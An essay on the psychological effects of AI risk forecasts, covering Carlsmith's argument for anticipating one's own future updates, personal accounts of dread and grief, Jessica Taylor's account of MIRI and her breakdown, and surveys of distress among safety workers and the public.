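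People can start to feel a forecast without learning much that is new. In April 2023 researchers described putting 25 AI characters into a small simulated world like the game *The Sims*, where they held a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith looked at a picture of it, he felt that he was more likely to be living in a simulation himself. But he would already have given a very high probability to seeing something like it, and a friend had told him months earlier to expect it. He thought his gut feeling should not have changed.

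A forecast can also become frightening as its date gets closer. One LessWrong commenter had guessed, some 20 years in advance, that the Singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, wouldn't come before 2025 to 2045. At the time it seemed like science fiction, and rather fun. When 2025 arrived, the forecast had hardly changed, but the commenter now expected to pay for college and then retire during those years, and started to think about their children dying.

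The evidence that a colleague's fear makes people feel a forecast they already hold is weaker. Bengio and his mentor, Geoffrey Hinton, both raised the alarm in the spring of 2023, but Bengio spoke out first and told TIME that they had reached their conclusions without talking to each other. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, was not persuaded by his friends' alarm. A better example is a LessWrong user who was badly shaken when Eliezer Yudkowsky published a despairing April Fools' Day post in 2022. The user's belief that humanity would probably not survive felt raw for almost exactly 18 months, and then came to feel like an ordinary fact. It's hard to tell whether the user was shaken because Yudkowsky's despair was upsetting or because it showed what a well-informed person believed.

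Sometimes people begin to feel a forecast when an argument that had reassured them fails. In 2026 a LessWrong user wrote that they had begun to feel "viscerally" that AI might kill them within five years. They had briefly felt this way some years earlier, when they first encountered the arguments, but had calmed down by collecting reasons why language models would never scale up to superintelligence. These "barely-above-subconscious" reasons had stopped reassuring them in the past few weeks, and the user now had nightmares and brooded a lot. Bengio's calm had also depended on a technical claim, that neural networks still lacked deliberate reasoning, until GPT-4 made it hard to maintain.

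All this testimony comes from people who came to feel something and chose to write about it. Hundreds of millions of people have talked to a chatbot, and most presumably didn't start fearing for their lives. These accounts show what can set off the feeling in someone who already knows the arguments, but not how often this happens.

### The case for worrying in advance

Carlsmith concluded that much of his alarm in 2023 had come too late. He thought that if he could predict that better AI would frighten him, he should have taken that into account beforehand.

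1. AI will probably become much more capable.
2. When it does, I will give a higher p(doom) than I do today.
3. I have good reason to trust that later judgement.
4. My probability today should equal the average of the probabilities I might hold later, weighted by how likely I am to hold each.

It follows that if today's p(doom) is below that average, it is too low.

The fourth premise is a standard result in probability theory, and it still allows people to predict the direction in which they will change their mind. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in the newspaper, has a 99% chance of their confidence rising to 100% and a 1% chance of it falling to zero. They will almost certainly become more confident, but the weighted average of the two outcomes is still 99%.

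Now take someone whose p(doom) is 20%, and who sees a 60% chance that the next model will raise it to 40%. That possibility alone contributes

0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24,

or 24%, to the average. Even if their p(doom) would fall to zero in every other case, they can't coherently hold 20% today. If it would stay at 20% in the other cases, the average is 32%. They can raise today's figure, or decide that the next model is less likely to persuade them than they thought (at 20% today, the chance of reaching 40% can be at most half). They can also decide that their future reaction would be a mistake, which means giving up the third premise.

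The same calculation applies to reassuring arguments. Suppose the LessWrong user had been 70% confident that language models would stall, and would have given a p(doom) of 40% if they didn't stall. Those estimates already implied a p(doom) of at least 12% (30% × 40%).

Carlsmith's example is GPT-6, which was then a distant prospect. He supposes an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", and compares what a person might guess about it in advance with what they would think once they encountered it.

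| | Chance | p(doom) guessed from a distance | p(doom) on meeting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 is scary smart | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-6 isn't | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | | 18% | 42% |

A person who holds 18% would accept bad bets. Offered $30 for a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, on condition that GPT-6 turns out scary smart, they would agree to sell, because they expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case. When the model arrives they value it at $50, and by their own new estimate they have lost $20. (Collecting on a bet about doom is a problem that Carlsmith sets aside.)

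He had made a mistake of this kind himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI exists. This implied that he would feel 92% sure of avoiding catastrophe when faced with machines more capable than humanity. He didn't think he would feel nearly that confident, and soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

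The fourth premise implies that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will later be *x* times as high. The chance of its doubling, for example, is at most a half. This limit is very strict for people whose probability is tiny. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million, which leaves at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of his estimate ever reaching 1%. The limit is just as strict for someone who is 99.99% sure of doom, who should think it very unlikely that they will ever become hopeful.

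Some growing worry is consistent with all this. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, the first author of the 2023 survey of AI researchers. You are in a boat, 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead, and you think one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If, as you expect, you find no sign a mile on saying that the river is safe, the risk rises to 10%. AGI could be similar. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, has a p(doom) of 10% now and should expect it to double if AGI arrives. If their p(doom) jumps to 60% instead, either the evidence has been unexpectedly bad or the earlier figure was wrong.

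### Feelings are not probabilities

The third premise is the weakest. A person with a phobia of flying can predict that a crash will seem far more likely once they are on the plane, but that gives them no reason to raise their estimate now. Carlsmith discusses this example himself and replies that his future self will know more about AI than he does, and that being close to something helps people realise what they might otherwise only believe. He writes that he trusts the soldier to know what a casualty means, even though a journalist may have the accurate count.

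This example seems to count against Carlsmith, because the journalist still has the better figures. The soldier has learned how terrible a death is, which is a good reason to care more about preventing deaths but little evidence of how many there will be. Fear depends on how bad an outcome is as well as how likely it is, so a 1% chance of losing a child frightens people more than a 50% chance of losing a wallet. When Carlsmith writes that he expected to be more than "8% scared", he treats a feeling as a probability. His argument holds for people who can predict that they will *endorse* a higher number. His own two figures for 2070 were hard to defend together, and he could have noticed that by doing the arithmetic, without being scared.

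People's numbers are also rougher than the theory assumes. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10^50, and a second later changes it to one in 10^40. By the strict rule, they should have given that revision a chance of at most one in ten billion, but they had made up the first number on the spot. On some days Carlsmith himself can't see how things could go well, and on others the whole argument sounds oddly specific to him. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and answer based on that part. If so, a jump in someone's estimate after they try a new model may reflect what they are attending to more than what they have learned. Carlsmith also says it is better to admit a mistaken estimate and correct it than to keep it for the sake of consistency.

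People could not function if they felt every risk in proportion to its size. A 1% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and nobody can be 80 million times as upset as they would be about one. Most people live with the certainty of their own death by rarely feeling it, until perhaps a doctor gives them an estimate in months. A volunteer for a campaign to pause AI, replying to the frightened LessWrong user, was thankful that people can't emotionally grasp the end of the world. Carlsmith thinks that trying to make catastrophe more vivid is often unproductive, and that staying motivated and out of depression is a separate skill. Someone could follow his argument exactly, raise their estimate from 18% to 42%, and feel no different.

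## What forecasters say it feels like

Forecasters who react emotionally to their forecasts describe very different feelings. Some dread dying, some grieve for their children, and some can no longer picture a future to plan for. A few say they feel better than they used to.

In *Feelings about the end of the world*, Hutchinson (2026) describes her own reactions and those of unnamed friends and acquaintances in the effective altruism community. Before GPT-4 came out, someone asked on the EA Forum how shorter timelines were affecting people, and about a dozen replied. A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety has published six typical cases, altering details so that clients can't be recognised. These accounts are good evidence of what the feelings are like but not of how common they are.

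### Dread

Some forecasters feel dread, a fear of dying at a time they can roughly predict. They often compare it to learning that they are seriously ill. One person in the EA Forum thread, whose timeline had shortened by about 20 years within a few months, wrote that it was like "receiving a terminal diagnosis", with all the uncertainty and few people to share it with. They went to counselling, and antidepressants helped.

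Another commenter in the thread was more exact, putting their short-term prognosis between those of prostate cancer and colorectal cancer. About 98% of Americans with prostate cancer and 65% of those with colorectal cancer survive it for five years, so the comparison implies a five-year risk of death between 2% and 35%. The 12% to 17% risk implied by Scott Alexander's numbers falls within that range, but covers fifty years. The commenter added that, unlike with cancer, everyone else in the world has the same disease and hardly anyone will believe you if you tell them. Doctors also base a cancer prognosis on thousands of earlier patients, and nobody has such a record for AI.

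This commenter's timeline had changed in two ways, each distressing in a different way. They now gave more probability to dates only a few years off, which produced the cancer-like prognosis. The time to their median date had also fallen by more than half, which put that date in their own middle age. If AI destroyed everyone they loved, they would be there when it happened. Some people argue that people should hope for AGI within their lifetimes, presumably because it might cure diseases and ageing, but this did not comfort the commenter. The first change can be frightening on its own, so a forecaster who revises only their early dates, as Alex Irpan did in 2024, can feel worse without moving their median.

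The worst of the dread often passes within weeks or months. The commenter with the cancer comparison had serious trouble between April and July of one year, including worse insomnia, then put AI risk back in an "abstract idea box" where it couldn't hurt them, apart from occasional flashes. Someone whose timeline had shortened sharply in 2020 reported being mostly back to their usual mood, though somewhat grimmer and with small flashes of sadness every day. One of Hutchinson's acquaintances was depressed for a couple of months after AI progressed faster than they had expected. None of these people reports becoming more optimistic, so they may have recovered because they stopped reacting emotionally to the forecast. Others had not recovered when they wrote. One person in the thread described "pretty serious mental health issues" and the misery of worrying about everyone dying, or worse.

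### Grief, mostly for particular people

Psychologists use the term *anticipatory grief* for sorrow over a loss that hasn't happened yet, such as a relative's expected death. Hutchinson's grief is for her son, who she fears might not reach adulthood. The idea of a century's worth of change in a single year terrifies her, but she writes that this "pales in comparison" to that grief. She admired *AI 2027* for making the danger concrete, and reading it left her in tears.

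Hutchinson explains the size of the fear by describing a friend whose spouse had developed a condition with a 1% chance of being fatal. Hutchinson found even that risk hard to fathom, because her greatest fear for most of her adult life had been her own husband's death. She isn't confident that humanity is even 99% likely to survive transformative AI. Alexander's p(doom) of 20% is twenty times the risk her friend's spouse faced.

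A different friend pointed out that on average AI will probably lengthen her son's life, and Hutchinson finds this surprisingly reassuring. The claim is easy to check with invented figures. Take a child who would live to 80 in a world without AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI kills the child at 10, a 70% chance that it makes no difference, and a 10% chance that it leads to medicine good enough for a life of 500 years. The average lifespan is

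0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 80 + 0.1 × 500 = 108 years,

which is 28 years longer than without AI. But almost the whole gain comes from the one case in ten with the very long life, and in one case in five the child still dies at 10. Parents don't usually accept that sort of gamble for their children, so it is interesting that the thought helps. It may work by reminding her that there is something to hope for, whatever the average is.

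Hutchinson notices that her feelings don't match her ethics. When she reasons about it, she thinks the worst thing about AI risk is the loss of everything valuable that might have existed over trillions of years, but her feelings are mostly about one boy. A commenter in the older thread described a similar mismatch. They had spent weeks in a daze after Eliezer Yudkowsky's despairing post of April 2022, and recovered by reflecting that they had expected to die in about 50 years anyway, and that 20 years still felt like a very long time. They admitted that this made humanity no safer, but said the part of them that was panicking "only cared about itself".

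Not all parents react as Hutchinson does. One father, who lectures on global catastrophes, replied to her that he thinks every day about whether his two-year-old son will grow up, and that it doesn't bother him very much. The boy spent his first days in neonatal intensive care, when his odds of survival were worse than they are now. The father thinks knowing about the risks has made him more grateful for their time together.

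Another kind of grief is for a life far longer than anyone has ever had. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* declares that "we are all terminal", but its author also mourns the thousands of years they had expected to live with the people they loved. The author is a transhumanist, someone who thinks technology can free people from ageing and other biological limits, and had spoken about this hope at their wedding in 2015. If AI kills them, they lose far more of the life they expected than someone who always expected to die at about 80, who would lose several decades. Optimism about technology is common among people who think hard about AGI, so losing hopes like these may partly explain why some of them find the prospect of doom so distressing.

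### Disorientation

Forecasters can also become disoriented, unable to picture the future clearly enough to plan for it or care about their plans, even if they don't expect disaster. One of Hutchinson's friends compares life with a short timeline to walking across a very high glass bridge. Mostly he looks ahead and everything seems normal, but now and then he looks down and the vertigo is overwhelming. He is cheerful by nature, and finds the experience stressful and disorienting but not harrowing.

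Hutchinson's friend is calm most of the time even though he suspects that the glass may not hold, unlike Tamar Gendler's visitors to the Skywalk, who are afraid of glass they trust. The image also explains why he can live with the belief: he has to keep walking, and he can usually choose where to look.

Another person Hutchinson spoke to now finds ordinary decisions difficult because they can no longer picture what each option would be like. People used to know roughly what it would be like to be the parent of a five-year-old, then a teenager, then an adult. If AI changes schools and work beyond recognition, that knowledge won't help, even for someone who expects the change to be wonderful.

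The psychotherapist's first case is an engineer at a company trying to slow ageing. He believes that AGI will either destroy humanity or create a utopia in which nobody ages, so he sees his work as pointless and leaves his job. He also wonders whether to bother investing, exercising or flossing his teeth. His reasoning is valid if AGI arrives very soon, but it neglects the chance that it doesn't. Alexander's timeline gives an even chance that AGI is more than seven years away, and the engineer could lose a tooth in that time if he stopped flossing.

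Shorter timelines can unsettle people who have become less afraid of AI. One forum user said that language models had shortened their timeline but lowered their p(doom), because the models might learn what people mean by "good" before they were capable of serious deception. The user still felt a new urgency, found that many old interests no longer made sense, and was thinking of retraining. This is only one person, but fear of extinction can't explain the change, which supports the idea that the expected date itself affects people.

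Other reports are harder to interpret. Someone in the EA Forum thread lost motivation after starting to take AI risk seriously at a gut level, and suspected that deep down they didn't believe their plans would work. They also mentioned mild seasonal depression and some unrelated troubles, either of which could have lowered their motivation.

### Isolation

Hutchinson has heard people describe two kinds of isolation. Some feel that the people around them don't take the possibility of upheaval seriously, so they have nobody to face it with. Others sympathise both with people who are worried and with people who aren't, and feel that everyone else has a tribe.

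Three of the psychotherapist's cases involve isolation. A scientist who lives far from the cities where AI safety researchers gather talks about the subject at his aunt's birthday party. His relatives are mildly curious, but he comes away feeling that they don't get it. A computer scientist finds the arguments for existential risk convincing, but she knows that some leading researchers regard worried people as weirdos, and the social pressure sometimes makes her doubt the arguments. An anxious woman who has recently learned about AI risk takes her fear to a therapist, who treats it as irrational. This makes her more anxious and leaves her feeling that even her therapist doesn't understand. Her fear rests on a forecast that some prominent experts share, so it differs from a fear of something experts agree is harmless, which a therapist could reasonably treat as irrational.

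People who share the belief can also be isolated from each other. Hutchinson writes that her community discusses probabilities and threat models far more readily than feelings, because people don't want to sound crazy by feeling too much or callous by feeling too little. She keeps quiet mainly because she doesn't want to think about it or upset anyone. She hadn't considered that the silence might do harm until someone pointed it out.

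The belief that cuts people off from their families can also bring them closer to colleagues. A reader replied to Hutchinson that they often feel isolated and hopeless when they dwell on the future, but are proud to belong to a community of people giving everything they can to the problem. These friendships are a comfort, but such friends can also become the only people whose opinion counts. Jessica Taylor says this was part of what went wrong for her at MIRI.

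### Guilt

People who think they might reduce the danger can feel guilty whenever they aren't doing so. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* describes how "taking a weekend off can feel morally indefensible" to somebody trying to prevent extinction. With eight billion people alive, a weekend's work that lowered the risk of human extinction by just one part in ten billion would save 0.8 lives on average, so taking the weekend off can seem like letting a stranger die. But nobody can measure such a tiny effect, and the calculation assumes that an exhausted person works as well as a rested one.

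One of the psychotherapist's cases shows what can happen to someone who accepts this calculation. A student who considers AI safety the most important thing in his life is constantly working on it or thinking about it, and works harder than he ever has. He burns out without realising it, and becomes depressed because he can no longer work. The remaining case is a recent graduate so intimidated by the talent in the field that he can hardly bring himself to apply for jobs. When he finally does, every organisation rejects him, and he takes an ordinary job, which makes him sad. His trouble has more to do with a crowded job market than with when AGI will arrive, and medical or physics students could have much the same experience. The same is true of much of the student's burnout, though both have less excuse to stop because they believe the world is at stake.

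Guilt about past work is rarer in these reports, probably because few of the people writing them have built anything powerful. Yoshua Bengio's remark about building a bomb is the clearest example. Hutchinson describes a subtler guilt about having the wrong feelings. She sometimes feels she should face the future more squarely, including emotionally, but fears she would break if she did so for too long. On reflection, she believes her duty is to help improve the world, not to feel its sadness. She likes having friends who remind her of this.

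### People who feel little, or feel better

The person who started the EA Forum thread asked about excitement as well as terror. Few people reported excitement, though several said the emotional effect had been small. One of them had always feared frailty, dementia and poverty in old age more than dying, and said an early death would at least prevent those. They were scared of an *s-risk*, a future containing suffering on an enormous scale, which they thought less likely than extinction but far worse. They had mixed feelings about a recession, because it might delay AI by a year or two.

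The most upbeat commenter in the thread valued their time more than ever and expected interesting things to happen within four or five years. They also trusted their intuition more, felt less need to apologise for an unusual background, and worried much less about climate change. They attributed the last change partly to fast progress in fusion power.

A sense of purpose often accompanies distress instead of replacing it. The person who compared their situation to a terminal diagnosis moved their career towards AI and began throwing more parties for the people they loved. When a young writer's sombre post about AI worried readers on another forum, the writer replied that they were happy most days but also grieved more than most people do. Despite her fear, Hutchinson sometimes feels calmly confident that things will work out. She has no evidence for this and attributes it to her temperament.

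Much of this variation seems to come from what people already cared about. A forecast of early death matters far more to the parent of a small child than to someone who mainly fears old age. Hutchinson points out that parents whose child has cancer might feel mostly hope, since faster progress could bring a cure in time. Leaders of AI companies are selling AGI, so their public enthusiasm is weak evidence of what they feel in private.

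### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI

One account from this community describes a far more severe experience than the others and is much harder to interpret. Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She had turned down a better-paid job at Google because she thought AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, was more important. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) describes how she came to have a psychotic break in October 2017. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops on clear thinking and shared a social circle with MIRI. Two months after that essay, she published a longer account of the causes, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021). An infohazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information.

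Timelines were shortening while Taylor worked there. At a conference in early 2017, she heard another participant mention a "short timelines bug" going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years, or between 2022 and 2032. The leaders of MIRI and CFAR also shortened their timelines. One person noticed that his forecasts only ever moved earlier and decided to make the whole change at once, much as Joe Carlsmith later recommended.

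Taylor disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and she recalls others trying hard to change her mind. Someone in the community told her that if she thought AGI was far off, she must believe she was better than Eliezer Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging how to reason.

MIRI also became secretive. By Taylor's account, researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project would then have to reveal that they had one. Instead, they were supposed to go to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch. When she considered writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, people discouraged her, arguing that open discussion of the question among rationalists would make AI come sooner. Her job also required her to think about scenarios in which an AI tortures enormous numbers of people, which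 her colleagues considered unlikely but too terrible to ignore. Over time she came to feel that solving the alignment problem was uniquely her responsibility.

She left MIRI in June 2017. Three or four months later she took a psychedelic drug as part of an attempt to fix several psychological problems, and then lost three nights of sleep. She began to hallucinate, and believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed significant parts of the world. She was catatonic for days, afraid that she would hurt someone if she moved. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and another two in a halfway house. She was then severely depressed for months, and four years later she had not fully recovered.

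Taylor believes her work led directly to her delusions. For more than a year, people had encouraged her to take seriously the idea that a blog post about forecasting could help destroy the world. She suggests it was unsurprising that she then came to believe she could destroy everything through "subtle mental movements".

She names many other causes. In *Occupational Infohazards* she argues that the main harm came from having to think about frightening ideas without being able to discuss them, rather than from the ideas themselves. Her friends often talked about evil and the possibility of controlling other people's minds, and she was reading about evil and spiritual development. When she fell ill, friends looked after her at home for about a week and pressed her to sleep, which made her too anxious to sleep. One medicine that a friend suggested made the psychosis worse, and she thinks another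 may have contributed to the catatonia. She also lists 23 people who influenced her breakdown, including her former manager, Carl Jung and Jesus Christ. The list is partly a protest against blaming any one of them, but it also shows that even she could do little to rank the causes.

### The replies

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought Taylor had left out the most important cause. She belonged to a group of friends around a former head of MIRI. Alexander wrote that this man taught people to see normal society and MIRI as corrupt and traumatising, and that the group encouraged psychedelics. He believed the mixture of drugs and paranoia had caused several cases of psychosis. The man disputed this when they spoke, and Alexander added a more cautious note to his comment. They agreed that a number of related cases had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community. Alexander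 still suspected that the man's ideas had unintentionally contributed, and the man still denied it.

Taylor replied that she had tried psychedelics before she talked with him much, and that he was one of the friends who decided she should go to hospital. Another person who knew him and had been psychotic wrote that the main cause in their case was casual drug use, for which he had told them off. In *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, the discussion beneath her second post, Taylor acknowledged "a political motive" for defending him, because he is her friend. She thought this had made her write more like a lawyer, but she maintained that he was not a primary cause.

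Taylor's former colleagues confirmed some of the facts and disputed others. One researcher, who was at MIRI for almost exactly the same period, agreed that its leaders had moved sharply towards shorter timelines and had repeatedly tried to persuade Taylor and others. The researcher saw nothing sinister in this, because the leaders sincerely believed in the shorter timelines and wanted their team to take them seriously. MIRI did become more secretive, the researcher wrote, but mainly because DeepMind and OpenAI were now competing and would immediately use any advance MIRI published. The researcher could not recall any ban on knowing roughly what a colleague was working on. They had also kept up their friendships outside MIRI, while Taylor found that she and others grew distant from old friends and family.

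Nate Soares, Taylor's manager at MIRI, wrote that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood. For instance, Taylor remembered him telling her that the pieces needed for AGI probably already existed, and encouraging her to work out how to put them together. She took this as a demand that she solve a problem on which the fate of the universe depended, alone and without hints. Soares replied that he had not thought the pieces likely to exist, and had not expected either of them to produce a workable design. In the discussion of her second post, he called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Both may be remembering honestly, since a manager's passing speculation can sound very different to an employee who is already frightened.

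Anna Salamon, the former head of CFAR, first wrote that Taylor's account matched her own experience. Taylor had compared MIRI and CFAR with Leverage Research, another organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a former employee had recently described serious psychological harm. Two colleagues objected to Salamon's endorsement because they thought Leverage had been much worse. Salamon agreed that there were large differences and that her endorsement was giving people false impressions, but she did not withdraw her criticism of CFAR. In a comment that Taylor quotes in *Occupational Infohazards*, Salamon admits that she chose what to tell people in a way that was "more manipulative than I let on", and that she hoarded information to gain more control. This is some of the better evidence in the dispute because the admission went against her own interest. Someone who had spent six years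 at CFAR and then MIRI reported a very different experience from Taylor's, but did not think this made her account false.

### What one breakdown can show

Taylor's case is poor evidence of how a short timeline affects the person who holds it, because she apparently didn't hold one. A person who seems to have been in one of those conversations remembers her arguing that AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes. If AI forecasts harmed her, they did so through the behavior of other people who held them. Perhaps the leaders expected AGI soon, so they guarded their research and pressed their staff to agree, which left a frightened employee with nobody to talk to. Her colleague disputes that this expectation led to the secrecy, and attributes it more to the competition between DeepMind and OpenAI.

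Some of what weighed on her didn't depend on when she expected AGI. Someone who expects it in 2060 can still believe that the future depends on a handful of researchers and that a careless publication might ruin it, and can feel enormous personal responsibility as a result. A short timeline makes that belief more urgent.

The order of events suggests that a psychedelic trip and lack of sleep were likelier triggers for Taylor's breakdown than the stress of her work. She had lived with the timelines and the secrecy for months, and had left MIRI by the time she became ill. The hallucinations came after the trip and three nights without sleep, and losing that much sleep can make even healthy people hallucinate. The stress may well have made her more vulnerable, though.

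The content of her delusions doesn't show whether her work made her ill either. People who become psychotic tend to build their delusions from whatever is around them. In the twentieth century many patients believed that radio waves were controlling them, but nobody concludes that radio made them ill. Taylor's belief that she could destroy the world with her thoughts clearly drew on MIRI's ideas, but we can't tell from her account whether in another job she would have stayed well or had the same illness with a different theme.

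Individual vulnerability is the hardest part to judge from outside. One reader of *Occupational Infohazards* felt strongly that the conditions it describes would not have caused them any problems, and wondered what sort of person would be affected. Taylor says that online questionnaires suggest she is mildly schizotypal, meaning prone to unusual perceptions and ideas like those of schizophrenia but much milder. But she wrote this four years after her breakdown, so these traits may partly result from what happened.

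Five possible influences were present at once: the forecast, secrecy, group pressure, drugs and whatever made Taylor personally vulnerable. Her case alone therefore can't show what the forecast contributed. That would require comparing many people who differ in their timelines and in little else. The colleague who overlapped with her offers a rough comparison. They lived through the same shift in timelines and at least some of the same secrecy, but didn't describe a breakdown of their own. This suggests that the shift and the secrecy were not enough by themselves to cause one, though they may still have contributed to hers.

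The milder reports on the EA Forum are probably better evidence of how the forecast itself affects people. Those writers say their distress began when they came to expect transformative AI sooner, and most don't mention drugs or secrecy, although people don't list everything in a forum comment.

Taylor's account supports fairly well the idea that secrecy can make fear worse. She says that the more she talks about her experiences, the calmer and healthier she feels, which fits what other people report about being alone with the belief. The best example she could remember of MIRI's leaders looking after her mental health in these matters was a referral to Salamon for advice on the psychology of keeping secrets, which she didn't take up.

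## How common distress is, and whether the forecast causes it

A 2026 survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes self-improvement tools, comes closest to a count of how many forecasters are distressed. Clearer Thinking's founder, Spencer Greenberg, discussed the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers.

The survey covered much more than AI, and Greenberg gave no separate figures for AI safety. Respondents answered an open invitation on the EA Forum for people who worked, or had once worked, on "high-impact problems", including existential risk, climate change, animal welfare and global health. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people stopped partway. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years.

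Given a list of psychological difficulties, the median respondent chose six that they faced in their work. Difficulty switching off was the most common (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for one's job and having it only by mistake (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%), and anxiety or worry (54%). Loneliness or isolation affected 32%, hopelessness or depression 29%, and relationship difficulties 28%. Only 22% chose fear of death, whether their own or other people's. About half (52%) said such problems hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have a clinical disorder such as major depression.

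Rodriguez (2026), who hosted the episode, says about 80 people responded. Even in a random sample of that size, each percentage would have a margin of error of roughly ten points. The gap between imposter syndrome and anxiety could therefore be due to chance, but fear of death does seem much rarer than trouble switching off.

The most common complaints are ones a junior doctor or lawyer might make. Hopelessness and fear of death, which fit an expectation of catastrophe better, are among the least common. This is some evidence that the forecast isn't the main source of distress, but it is weakened by the fact that respondents work on different problems. Somebody who works on animal welfare has no special reason to fear dying. If half the respondents worked on problems like that, and all the fear of death came from the other half, 44% of that other half would fear death, double the overall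 rate.

The survey may also overstate how much the work harms people's mental health. A couple of respondents complained that the question about how difficult the work had been for their mental health gave them no way to answer that it had helped. Some said their anxiety went down once they started working on the problem. If that is common, people who expect catastrophe but aren't working to prevent it may be more distressed than the people in the survey.

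Several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most advanced AI models, had taken leave because of mental difficulties, according to a September 2026 *Financial Times* report cited by Lee (2026) in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. A few cases don't show how common such leave is at the institute, and many employers of that size could probably report the same.

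### The public is anxious about AI too

AI also worries a large share of people who have never published a forecast about it. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026), 53% of 2,201 adults were somewhat or very anxious about the impact of emerging technology, including AI, up from 44% a year earlier. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) found that 61% agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI, though only 21% agreed strongly. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) describes a September CNN poll in which three-quarters of Americans said the growth of AI left them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited.

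The public's worries overlap only partly with those of forecasters. Verasight found that 72% of respondents expect AI to reduce job opportunities. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that people in Chapman University's annual survey feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared climate change. But many also worry about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of American liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned about it, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, so politics must have something to do with who became worried.

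The rates of anxiety among Greenberg's respondents (54%) and American adults (53%) aren't directly comparable, because the respondents were describing their work and the adults were describing technology in general. The similar rates therefore don't show that working on these problems makes no difference. Loneliness is also hard to compare. The American Psychiatric Association found that 42% of adults feel lonely at least once a week, which is more than the 32% in Greenberg's survey, but his respondents didn't have to say how often they felt lonely.

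Psychologists have a more careful measure, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which asks people how far they agree with 21 statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025) gave it to 3,270 adults in Germany. The average total was 69.6 out of a possible 147, or 3.3 per statement, which leans slightly toward disagreement. People who were more anxious about AI also had more symptoms of general anxiety. The correlation was 0.34, so either score accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other, but it doesn't show which causes which.

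Average scores were highest among women, older people, retired people and people with little education, while the people in Greenberg's survey were mostly young. The scale also never mentions extinction, which many forecasters fear most. Eight of its statements are about learning to use AI, and others are about losing jobs or finding humanlike robots creepy. A programmer who expects AI to kill everyone but enjoys using it to write code could get a fairly low score.

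Some published figures on existential fear are much higher but not very informative. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that 96% of 300 participants feared death "in the context of rapid AI advancements". But one of the statements behind that figure, which 90% said yes to, was "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety". People can agree with that without having thought about AI.

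### The forecast or the job

Many people who work on AI safety think that facing a possible catastrophe is a distinctive psychological burden. Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk, and says their clients can end up in a "chronic, low-grade emergency state". The body's alarm response is meant for short bursts of action, but it may never shut off in somebody who is regularly reminded that humanity is in danger.

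In an EA Forum discussion of the survey, Zsolt Kelly Bene suspected a more ordinary explanation, that AI safety may simply have reproduced the conditions of other ambitious intellectual work, where people work long hours, compete for status and don't know whether they will have a job next year. The commenter also pointed out that people in the field have a motive to prefer the first explanation, because it is flattering to believe that they suffer because their work is important.

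The argument that AI safety work is distinctively distressing has three steps, each open to dispute. The first is that people in the field report high rates of distress. The second is that ordinary working conditions can't explain this, because AI safety is well funded. The third is that the distress must therefore come from the subject itself.

To see whether the rates are high, Zsolt Kelly Bene compared Greenberg's results with research on academics, found with GPT's help. The figures for academics come from two large international surveys by the journal *Nature*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) and smaller studies in Australia and Berlin.

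| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Academics | Who the academics were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work taking over life | 68% have difficulty switching off | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns | 6,320 doctoral students, *Nature*, 2019 |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% often have imposter thoughts | 302 doctoral students in Australia |
| Anxiety | 54% report anxiety or worry | 17% have clinically significant symptoms | Doctoral students, meta-analysis |
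| Depression | 29% report hopelessness or depression | 24% have clinically significant symptoms | Doctoral students, meta-analysis |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% are severely or very severely lonely | 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin, during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% have considered cutting back or leaving | 51% have considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns | 7,600 postdocs, *Nature* |

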